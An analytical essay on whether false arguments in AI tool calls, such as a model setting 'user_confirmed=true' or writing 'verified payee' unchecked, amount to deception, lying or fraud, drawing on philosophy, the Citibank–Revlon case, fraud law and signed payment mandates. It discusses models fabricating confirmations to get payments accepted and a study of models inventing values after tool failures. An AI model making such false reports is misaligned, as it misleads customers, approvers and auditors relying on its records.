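According to the traditional philosophical analysis, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false. A parser has no beliefs, so nobody can deceive it in this sense. A false argument doesn't usually make it malfunction either. If a call contains a stranger's account number and the program pays the stranger, the program has worked as designed. Similarly, a thermostat next to a hot lamp may leave the heating off in a cold room without being faulty.

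Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* why many researchers want a broader definition of deception. Fireflies of one species lure males of another by copying its mating signal, and then eat them, but fireflies probably have no intentions about what other fireflies believe. In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore defined deception without mentioning beliefs or intentions. On his definition, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state of the world or raises the probability of some other state. It is deceptive if the sender systematically sends misinformation and benefits at the receiver's expense.

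The probabilities depend on how often the sender uses each signal in each state, so the receiver can be very simple. Skyrms discusses bacteria, and Fallis and Lewis suggest in a footnote that one might even speak of deceiving simple machines.

An attestation argument can carry misinformation in this sense. Suppose customers confirm 80 of 100 payments, and the model writes `user_confirmed=true` for those 80 and for 10 of the other 20. Then:

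```text
P(confirmed)        = 80/100 = 0.80
P(confirmed | true) = 80/90  = 0.89
```

In the ten false cases, the argument raises the probability that a confirmation took place when none did. The model might also "benefit" if its training rewarded completed payments, because the training would then reinforce the false value. Fallis and Lewis say the benefit condition is meant to separate deception from accidents. A miscopied account number is normally an accident, since there is no reason for training to favour it.

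However, the bank or the customer bears the loss, not the program, so Skyrms's definition fits only if the program and the bank together count as the receiver. Even then, it doesn't fit the memo if the program is the memo's only reader. The program does the same thing whatever the memo contains, so the sender can't benefit from its response.

One of Skyrms's own games illustrates a more general problem with his definition. Fallis and Lewis present the game as a story about an imaginary animal. Each female is equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and the male chooses where to mate. In each cell, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

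| Female | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal, and aquatic females send another. After the shared signal, the male's expected payoff is 8 on the beach and 5 on land or in the water, so he chooses the beach. Skyrms counts the signal as deception when an amphibious female sends it. It raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. If the male had known her type, she would have got 2 instead of 10, and he would have got 10 instead of 8.

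Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that the shared signal is true because it means "terrestrial or amphibious". Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, similarly argues that the male is less well informed than he could be, but not misled. The objection seems right, since a vague argument such as `payee_type="person_or_business"` isn't deceptive merely because the sender knows more.

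Godfrey-Smith suggests asking whether a use of a signal would undermine the signaling system if that use became more common. By this test, sending `user_confirmed=true` when the user hasn't confirmed is deceptive, because a bank would stop relying on the field if it were usually inaccurate. But *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* presents games in which deceptive signals can occur at any frequency without undermining communication. A bank might also keep a worthless field for years because older software requires it.

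### The people and models who read the call

An employee or customer who has to approve the call sees the memo before the money moves. She will probably infer that someone has compared account 4471 with the payee's name. This is reasonable if she knows that the bank adds the memo only after a check. But if the model writes the memo, she is relying on the model she is supposed to be checking, and her check may be the only one.

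The account holder may find "verified payee" on her statement a month later. She is likely to think the bank wrote this, and perhaps that it refers to the name check that banks in the euro area must now offer. Her inference is reasonable, because the statement doesn't show that a model wrote the memo.

A developer who reads the log can find out that `memo` accepts any text. She can also search for an earlier call to `get_account` or `verify_payee`, and if there is none, she should conclude that the memo is unsupported. She would be careless to rely on it without checking.

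For an auditor, or a court deciding who bears a loss, the log is good evidence that the model sent those words at a certain time, but much weaker evidence that anyone verified the payee. A record that the checking function itself created, like the one behind the token `pt_9c27e1`, would be better evidence of verification.

A language model may read the call later, when the customer asks it to send another 300 euros to the same account. It may take the memo as evidence that the payee was checked, and skip a new check. This is a poor inference if the model has the full transcript, which contains no lookup. But an application may shorten a long transcript or pass only a summary to a second model. The shortened text doesn't show whether the lookup never took place or was cut, so a model reading it has more reason to trust the memo. If that model then writes "verified payee" in its own call, the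 next reader will find two memos that seem to support each other.

### Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders

Approval by several people doesn't help much if they all misread an instruction in the same way. In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. Courthouse News' *Citibank wins $500 million at Second Circuit* reports that the bank meant to send the lenders 7.8 million dollars in interest but also repaid the outstanding principal. The total was about 900 million dollars.

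Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan described the error in his findings of February 2021. To pay the interest, the staff entered a repayment of the whole loan in the bank's software and tried to divert the principal to an internal account, called a wash account. Three fields controlled where the principal went:

| Field | What the staff entered | What the software needed |
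|---|---|---|
| PRINCIPAL | the wash account | the wash account |
| FRONT | nothing | the wash account |
| FUND | nothing | the wash account |

One contractor made the entries, another checked them, and a Citibank manager approved them. All three believed that filling in PRINCIPAL alone would keep the principal inside the bank, although the software's manual listed two other fields as necessary too. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave anyway.

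The software executed the entries as designed, and nobody was trying to deceive anyone. A field name misled the staff because it seemed to describe exactly what they wanted. The two people who reviewed the entries read it the same way, so their approval added little protection. A screen that showed the effect of the instruction, "About 900 million dollars will leave the bank", would probably have helped more than another reviewer.

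The lenders didn't see the entries, but they had to interpret the payment. According to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022), they argued that the amount was exactly what Revlon owed and that they had no reason to expect such a bad error from a sophisticated bank. Some returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled for them under a New York doctrine called discharge for value, which can let creditors keep a mistaken debt payment if they had no notice of the mistake.

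FX News Group's *Citi secures win in appeal case regarding $500M payment error* (2022) reports that the Second Circuit Court of Appeals vacated that judgment on 8 September 2022. The vote was 3–0, according to Claims Journal. Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the lenders couldn't rely on the doctrine because the debt wasn't due for another three years. Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) adds that the court considered the transfer unusual enough to put the lenders on notice of an error. So although the amount was right, the lenders weren't entitled to assume that Citibank had meant to send it.

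### Misleading names in code

Field names can mislead experienced programmers too, even when they can read the code. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to work out what six short Java functions from widely used software libraries did. The researchers hid the functions' names. For each function, some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while the others first saw single letters such as `a` and `b` and received the original names in two stages.

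| Function | Time with original names | Time starting with letters | Wrong or abandoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 min | 7–19 min | none reported |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 min | 12.5–22 min | none reported |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 min | 15–18 min | none reported |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 min | 5–11 min | none reported |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 min | 8–12 min | two of four with original names |
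| `abbreviateMiddle` | about the same in both groups | about the same in both groups | two with original names |

The original names made a statistically significant difference to speed for the first three functions in the table. For `replaceChars` and `abbreviateMiddle`, only developers who saw the original names from the start failed to find the right answer. `replaceChars` replaces individual characters, but its parameters `searchChars` and `replaceChars` led developers to think that it replaced one piece of text with another, and two of them still thought so after reading the code. In `abbreviateMiddle`, a variable called `targetSting` (a typo for "targetString") held a number.

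The experiment was small, and all nine developers were men at the same company. But Avidan and Feitelson hadn't chosen the functions for their bad names, and were surprised to find problems in half of them. In 79% of cases, developers found parameter names more useful than the names of variables inside the function. This matters because someone who approves a function call normally sees the parameter names but not the code that could correct a wrong impression.

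Names can also mislead language models. In 2023, Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested models on Python code that swapped the names of two built-in functions, so that `len` printed text and `print` measured length. The models tended to continue the code as if the names had kept their usual meanings, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones. Today's models are much better at programming and may well notice such a swap. But a model that calls a tool normally can't read the tool's code, so it is less able to discover that a name is wrong.

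### What the user is told when a call fails

Most users see only the model's account of what happened, not the call itself. That account can be false if the model misreads the tool's reply. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with requests for exact values, such as a bank balance. Each model had to call a tool, which returned nothing usable however often the model tried.

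Another model classified the responses. It counted responses as dishonest if they presented a value without a warning, or declined to give one for an invented reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances." The main experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on 688 requests. Its instructions were to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Overall, 14.1% of its responses were dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on the type of failure.

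| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder marked as redacted | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable data | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

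When the tool reported an error, the model told the user about the failure. Many of its false answers followed a misleading reply, in which the status was "ok" but the requested value was missing. A programmer could prevent many of these false answers by making the function return an error whenever it has no usable value.

The percentages don't show how many users would end up with false beliefs. Sethi and colleagues count both "The current balance is #Zx!!" and an invented balance of $4,182.30 as fabrications, but only the second is likely to fool anyone.

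The rate also varied with the instructions. Without the sentence about relying on the tool's value, it was 10.2%. With the standard instructions of CrewAI, a framework for building systems that use tools, it was 24.7%, although that test used a slightly different procedure. Sethi and colleagues examined nine such frameworks and found that none included instructions on what the model should do when a tool failed.

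Adding an instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Responses improved on 92 requests and worsened on one. An instruction only to check the tool's reply reduced the rate to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to the explicit option of reporting a failure, which resembles the "insufficient evidence" option that helped some models with required fields.

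Every tool in the experiment failed, so the results don't show whether the new instruction would make models report failures when the data is fine. The grader was a model from the same family as the one being tested, and the researchers checked its grades against human judgement on only 30 responses. The requests were for information, not actions, but a payment function could create the same problem. If `transfer` returned `{"status": "ok", "data": null}` after failing to move the money, the model might well tell the customer that Mara had been paid.

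### What a sender owes to overhearers

Speakers normally adapt what they say to particular listeners. *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) gives an example in which Anne mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre. Pierre may have met many people, but he understands that she means Jacques because he knows that is the only meeting she knows about. A stranger at the next table is an overhearer, someone who hears a message without being its addressee. He can't work out whom Anne means, and she has done nothing wrong by not making it clear to him.

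Overhearers also can't ask for clarification. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how conversation partners suggest other wordings and ask for repeats until they understand each other, and they found that hearing such an exchange wasn't equivalent to taking part in it. Similarly, an auditor who finds "verified payee" in a log could ask the model what "verified" meant, but the model might have no information beyond that log.

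The psychologists Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer distinguished four attitudes that a speaker can take towards overhearers, and each has a counterpart in calls:

- *Indifference*: the sender copies an internal code into the call without considering who else may read it.
- *Disclosure*: the sender writes "account number supplied by customer, not checked" so that later readers will understand.
- *Concealment*: the sender uses a token so that people who read the log can't tell whom the customer paid.
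- *Disguisement*: the sender writes "verified payee" so that an auditor will believe there was a check.

Indifference and concealment are often acceptable, because a speaker doesn't have to make herself clear to everyone who might overhear. Disguisement is harder to defend, because even someone with no right to an explanation can object to being deceived. A model may also write a false memo without meaning to deceive anyone, for example because similar calls in its training data had one. The auditor is then just as wrong about the payee, but the sender was careless or badly trained, not deceptive.

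Some readers other than the parser are addressees, though, rather than overhearers. The application shows the call to the approver to get her decision, so she is an addressee of the request for approval. The memo, which the program ignores, is addressed to the people and models who may read it later, if to anyone. A single call can therefore have different audiences for different arguments, with `account` meant for the program and `memo` for later readers.

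Being able to foresee a reader doesn't make her part of the audience. A man who talks loudly on his phone on a train knows that other passengers can hear him, but he isn't talking to them. Similarly, a hacker who steals the log is an eavesdropper, however predictable the theft was. The auditor's position is different because the bank keeps the log partly so that she can rely on it. The sender needn't explain every code to her, but a field that exists to inform her should contain only statements for which the sender has evidence.

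## Can a false argument be a lie or a fraud if only a program receives it?

Suppose a customer wants to pay Mara 200 euros at account 4471 but asks the bank to wait for her final go-ahead. Nobody has looked up the account, and the go-ahead hasn't come. Here are three calls that a sender might make anyway:

```python
transfer(amount=200, account="4417")                        # mistyped number
transfer(amount=200, account="4471")                        # assumes a check never made
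transfer(amount=200, account="4471", user_confirmed=True)   # she has confirmed nothing
```

All three are faulty, but only the third plainly states a falsehood. Under the most widely accepted definition of lying, nobody can lie to a parser, though a person can lie to a bank through one. But in Britain, a person can commit fraud by dishonestly submitting a false statement to a machine, even if nobody ever reads it. Both lying and fraud require a sender who can be dishonest, and it is doubtful whether a language model can be.

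### The traditional definition of lying

Suppose first that a bank employee types the calls. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition has four conditions:

1. The speaker makes a statement.
2. She believes that the statement is false.
3. She makes it to another person, or to something she takes for a person.
4. She intends that person to believe it.

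Commands aren't statements, so the first condition excludes the mistyped number and the unchecked account. `account="4417"` specifies where the money should go, and the employee who mistypes it also believes she has entered the right number. The false confirmation, however, does contain a statement.

The second condition depends on what the speaker believes, not on the facts. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner has lied. Similarly, if the employee enters `user_confirmed=True` believing that the customer hasn't confirmed, she meets this condition even if the customer has just told a colleague to go ahead.

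The third condition rules out lying to robots, or to anything else the speaker believes isn't a person. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can lie to other people through machines, for example by giving false answers to questions on a cash machine. By that standard, the employee lies to a colleague who reads the confirmation before releasing the payment, if she wants him to believe it. If she knows nobody will read it, she can't intend anyone to believe it, and the fourth condition fails.

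Some philosophers reject the third condition. One of their examples is a homeowner who wakes in the night and, in case there are burglars downstairs, shouts that he is bringing his rifle, although he has no rifle. It seems reasonable to call this a lie, even though he doesn't know if anyone is there. A customer who makes a false statement on an online form without knowing whether a clerk will read it is in a similar position. The homeowner example gives less support to the idea that someone can lie when she is certain that only a program will receive her words.

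Philosophers also disagree about whether a speaker can lie to an overhearer. In the film *Capricorn One*, an astronaut taking part in a faked Mars landing speaks to his wife while his handlers listen. He mentions a family trip to Yosemite that she knows never happened. Some philosophers hold that he lies to the handlers, although he is speaking to her. If they are right, an employee who enters a false confirmation for an auditor to find is also lying to the auditor.

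The fourth condition faces the most serious objection. A witness who fears a violent defendant may give false testimony without expecting or wanting anyone to believe it, and many philosophers say he is still lying. An employee who enters `True` only to get past the check resembles this witness, as does someone who ticks "I have read the terms and conditions" without reading them.

Some of these philosophers require the speaker to *warrant* her statement, or guarantee that it is true, instead of requiring that she intend to deceive. The false confirmation fits this version fairly well. The bank can accept a guarantee even though a parser can't, just as it can accept a signed form that its staff file without reading.

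### Lying by presupposing a falsehood

The call with the unchecked account contains no false statement, but it may seem to presuppose that the account was checked. In *Lying with Presuppositions*, Viebahn (2020) argues that people can lie through what they presuppose. In his main example, Harry wants Rosa to think that his friend John is rich, so he asks her, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" Harry knows that John has no car. A question doesn't usually assert anything, so if Harry has lied, the lie must be in what his question presupposes.

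Viebahn tests this by asking what the speaker could sincerely deny claiming. If Dennis plans to go to a party but avoids a question about it by saying "I have to work", he can later sincerely deny claiming that he wasn't going, so he has misled his friend without lying. Harry, however, can't sincerely deny claiming that John owned a Mercedes. His question also seems no more honest than "John owns a Mercedes. Did you know that?", whose first sentence would clearly be a lie.

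Ordinary speakers tend to agree. In a study that Viebahn summarises, participants judged seven of eight questions with false presuppositions to be lies about 90% of the time, even when they could choose "misleading" instead. *Can a Question Be a Lie* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) found that people also judge imperatives with false presuppositions to be lies, which matters here because a function call resembles an imperative more than a question.

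Viebahn therefore proposes a definition based on commitment. Speaker A lies to B if there is a claim *p* such that:

```text
A performs a communicative act addressed to B with the content p,
A thereby commits herself to p, and
A believes that p is false
```

Committing to a claim means, roughly, taking responsibility for defending it if someone challenges it. Viebahn leaves a full account of commitment for later work. The definition of lying doesn't mention an intention to deceive, so it can cover the frightened witness.

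The philosopher Andreas Stokke disagrees, because he holds that a lie must be part of what the speaker says and that a presupposition is not. In his view, Harry only misleads Rosa. *Lies are assertions and presuppositions are not* (2024) also argues against Viebahn, and notes that most philosophers accept both claims in its title. Cooney (2025), in *Lying is the Most Fun a Girl Can Have With Presupposition*, describes a growing tension between theories like Stokke's and the experimental evidence. The experiments show how people use the word "lie", and a philosopher could reply that people use it loosely.

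Another objection is that Harry's question might also *entail* that John owns a Mercedes, and that could be what makes it a lie. Viebahn answers with sentences that presuppose something without entailing it. For example, Anne has no brother but says "If my brother is out, I'm going to practice the trombone". Her sentence doesn't entail that she has a brother, but she still seems to be lying about having one.

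Even if Viebahn is right about Harry and Anne, his argument doesn't apply to `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")`. An employee who sent this call could truthfully say, "I never claimed that I'd checked the account." Comparing the call with an explicit version gives the same result. "I've checked account 4471. Send 200 euros to it" contains a claim that "Send 200 euros to account 4471" lacks. A colleague who knows that the bank's rules require a check may still infer that the employee made one, so the employee may have misled him, as Dennis misled his friend.

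The words "the account I checked" presuppose a check, and a developer could build a similar presupposition into a call by naming the parameter `verified_account`. The employee would then have to write `verified_account="4471"` whether or not anyone had verified the account, because the function has no other field for the number.

An employee who fills in `verified_account` may not be committing herself to the claim that the account was checked. Viebahn discusses an example of Stalnaker's in which a speaker refers to Mary's partner as "her husband", knowing that they aren't married, because the other person has already called him that. The speaker goes along with the false presupposition to avoid a digression, and isn't lying. The employee may likewise be going along with the developer's wording. Her excuse is weaker if, according to the documentation, the field should be used only after a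 check.

In *Lying with Uninformative Speech Acts* (2023), Gaszczyk says that philosophers had considered only *informative* presuppositions as possible lies, and extends the discussion to uninformative ones. An informative presupposition tells the audience something new, as the one in Harry's question does. No presupposition informs a parser the way Harry's informs Rosa, because the parser doesn't come to believe anything.

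The table gives the results for an employee who knows that no person will read the call.

| Definition of lying | Mistyped number | Unchecked account | False confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | no | no | no |
| Any statement the speaker believes is false | no | no | yes |
| Viebahn's, based on commitment | no | no | yes, if the bank counts as the addressee |

### When the sender is a language model

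Most definitions treat a lie as a kind of assertion, so under them a model that can't assert anything can't lie. According to Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025), a system can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they serve to represent how things are, and those who interact with the system can sanction it.

In the view of Butlin and Viebahn, a language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Developers can train a model further so that its outputs are correct or agree with its sources, and such a model may meet the first requirement but still fails the second. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that this second requirement has three parts:

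- Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the third part with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. People track its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but it seems wrong to call this sanctioning, because nothing is bad for a thermometer. They see little reason to think that present chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so they reach the same conclusion about them.

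A bank can treat a model much like this thermometer, counting how often `user_confirmed=true` is wrong and retraining or replacing the model. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the false confirmation is closer to a bad reading than to a lie. This field may not meet even the first requirement. If training rewarded completed payments, the value `true` may serve to get calls accepted rather than to describe what the customer did.

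Williams and Bayne think there are cases between asserting and not asserting. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today isn't clearly making an assertion, but she comes close. They propose that chatbots, too, are *proto-asserters*, meaning that what they do has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only partly. As evidence they cite experiments in which researchers found directions in a model's internal activity that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the model treat false statements as true, or the reverse.

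This proposal doesn't settle whether there could also be "proto-lies". If the model wrote `true` while internally representing that the customer had *not* confirmed, the case would resemble lying more than if it had simply filled in the usual value.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* that a model's words have no meaning. If they are right, a model cannot lie, but the value `true` could still be wrong about the customer, just as a thermometer's reading can be wrong about the room.

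Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A model can take part in a practice governed by norms by adjusting its output when someone corrects it, but it may not treat its claims as commitments that others can hold it to. On this view, a model could respond to the rule against false confirmations without being answerable for breaking it.

Perhaps, then, the assertion belongs to someone else, on whose behalf the machine makes it. This idea is called *proxy assertion*. Williams and Bayne retell an example in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and he, not the child, is responsible for the request. They object that a typical conversation with a chatbot has no clear counterpart to the father. They allow that an organisation is a better candidate when it endorses a system's output in advance, as a police department might do with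 automatic traffic fines.

A payment assistant acts for an organisation or a customer, but its false confirmation is hard to attribute to either, and neither has lied. If the assistant speaks for the customer, she has told the bank that she confirmed the payment, although she neither said so nor authorised anyone to say so for her. If it speaks for the bank, the bank has made a false statement to its own software. The case is different if a person instructs the model to send `true` knowing that it is false, because that person is using the model much as the employee uses her keyboard.

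Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that proxies can't solve the problem in general. If someone tells you that a bank is open on Sundays, they owe it to you that this is true, and you can demand an apology or an excuse if it isn't. Löhr thinks that people who talk to a chatbot can't help treating the chatbot itself as the one that owes them this. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, or we should broaden our idea of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option. His argument has less force for a call to a parser, which has no such expectations, but it applies when the assistant tells the customer, "You confirmed this payment."

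### Fraud on machines

Courts and legislatures faced a similar problem when banks began to replace clerks with machines. Traditional fraud offences required someone to deceive a person, and a thief at a cash machine may deceive nobody. Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom dealt with this differently, which affects how much a message to a machine can convey without stating it.

In Kennison v Daire, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1986, a man had closed his bank account but kept his card. He used it to withdraw 200 dollars from a cash machine that was offline. When offline, the machine paid anyone with a card and the matching PIN, without checking whether the account was open. The prosecution charged him with larceny, or taking property without the owner's consent. He argued that the bank had consented by programming the machine to pay.

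The court rejected this argument because the machine couldn't consent for the bank, and no rule of law required the court to treat it as a person with authority to decide. The bank's programming had made the fraud easier, but that didn't mean the bank had agreed to pay people who had no account.

This reasoning holds even if the man told the machine nothing. The bank's consent depended on his having an account, even though the machine didn't check this and he didn't mention it. Likewise, a successful call to a permissive tool doesn't show that the operator agreed to the action.

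Under the United Kingdom's Fraud Act 2006, a false representation can be fraud even if only a machine receives it. A person commits fraud under section 2 by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. The representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person knows that it is, or might be. Under section 2(5), a representation may count as made if "it (or anything implying it)" is submitted in any form to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, with or without human intervention.

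The false confirmation fits this wording easily. An employee who enters `user_confirmed=True` to send a customer's money to a friend makes an express representation, even though only a program receives it. She can commit the offence even if the transfer fails.

The words in brackets extend section 2 to implied representations made to a machine. Entering someone else's PIN, for example, can imply that the person at the machine has permission to use the card. The section can apply even though a function call implicates nothing to a parser in Grice's sense, because the court decides what the submission implied and the device doesn't have to work it out.

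An employee who sends the second call could in principle be implying that she has checked the account, if the bank's procedures give the call that meaning. To commit fraud, she would also have to be dishonest and intend to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. Someone who skips the check because she is in a hurry will normally lack that intention. Mistyping the number isn't fraud, because the employee doesn't know that anything about it might be untrue.

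Germany created a separate offence, computer fraud, in section 263a of its Criminal Code. The ordinary offence of fraud requires a person who makes a mistake because of the deception. Section 263a instead requires the offender to damage someone's property by influencing the result of a data processing operation, with the intention of obtaining an unlawful benefit. It lists four ways to do this:

1. configuring the program incorrectly
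2. using incorrect or incomplete data
3. using data without authorisation
4. otherwise influencing the process without authorisation

A dishonest `user_confirmed=True` is a natural candidate for the second. Unlike the British offence, this one requires an actual loss, so it wouldn't apply if the customer owed Mara the money and lost nothing by the payment.

The third is harder to interpret, because someone can use correct data without authorisation, as when a thief enters the genuine PIN for a stolen card. German courts generally ask whether the same conduct would have deceived a clerk in the machine's place. Lawyers disagree about whether this imagined clerk should consider everything a human employee would find important or only the questions that the computer checks.

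The Federal Court of Justice took the second view in 2001, when it held that a rightful cardholder doesn't commit computer fraud by withdrawing cash that he can't or won't repay. A human clerk might take the withdrawal to imply that the customer intends to repay it. The cash machine checks whether he is within his withdrawal limit, but not whether he is willing and able to repay. A thief with a stolen card can still commit computer fraud, since the card and PIN serve to check that the right person is using the machine.

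The two imagined clerks can interpret the same call to `transfer` differently. Suppose a written policy allows an employee to pay only suppliers, but the function doesn't enforce the policy, and she uses the function to pay a friend. A clerk who considers everything would take her call to imply that the friend is a supplier, while a clerk who considers only what the program checks would take it to imply nothing about suppliers. If the developer adds a supplier check and the employee finds a way around it, the second clerk would also wrongly conclude that the friend is a supplier.

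On the second view, therefore, what a call implies depends on the program's code. That makes the offence more predictable, but it gives the least protection to operators whose tools do the fewest checks. These operators may have other remedies, since an employee who misuses her authority can break other laws or her contract. The first view protects them better, but it attributes assumptions to a message that the receiving program was never built to test.

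All three legal systems require a human offender. If a model sends a false confirmation without being instructed to, a prosecutor would have to find a person with the necessary knowledge and intention. A developer who merely failed to foresee the false value would normally lack both, though the bank might still owe the customer her money under payment law.

### Signed payment mandates

A bank can avoid part of this problem by not relying on the model to report that the customer agreed. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, a set of rules for purchases that software agents make on people's behalf. It replaces a bare claim of approval with *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what the customer approved.

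A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The customer's device keeps the private key and uses it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If someone changes the message afterwards, the check fails. AP2 is for buying from merchants, but a similar mandate for Mara's payment might look like this:

```json
{
  "payee": "Mara Vogel",
  "account": "4471",
  "amount": 200,
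  "currency": "EUR",
  "expires": "2026-10-08T12:00:00Z",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The model passes the mandate along with the call, and the parser compares the two. A model without the private key can write `user_confirmed=true`, but it can't produce a valid signature. It also can't change 200 to 300, or 4471 to 4417, without the parser detecting it. The mandate is like the token that proves an account check, except that it comes from the customer's device instead of the bank's server. The bank must also reject any mandate it has already used, or the model could send the same valid approval twice.

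The 2025 version of AP2 defined three kinds of mandate. A *cart mandate* is for a customer who is present. The merchant signs the exact contents and price, and the customer then approves and signs them. An *intent mandate* is for purchases the agent makes later, when the customer is away. It records the customer's instructions and limits, such as which merchants the agent may use and when the permission expires. A *payment mandate* shows the card network and the customer's bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

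The intent mandate's `user_cart_confirmation_required` field determines whether the agent must ask the customer to confirm before it buys anything. The customer sets this rule in advance, whereas `user_confirmed` reports something she is supposed to have done. If she signs a mandate with the field set to `false`, she waives the later confirmation herself, and the agent doesn't have to claim that one took place.

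A valid signature shows that someone used the customer's key to approve this content, but she may not have read it carefully, or a thief may have been holding her unlocked phone. If she copied Mara's account number wrongly, the signature is still valid, but for the wrong number. A mandate also covers only what its fields contain, so the mandate for Mara is no evidence that anyone looked up account 4471.

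Intent mandates leave more room for dispute because they include a description of the purchase in ordinary language. Suppose the customer signs "comfortable running shoes, under 100 euros, this week". A parser can check the price and the date. If the agent buys trail shoes that hurt her feet, the signed text is good evidence of what she asked for, but someone still has to interpret "comfortable" and decide whether the purchase matches the description.
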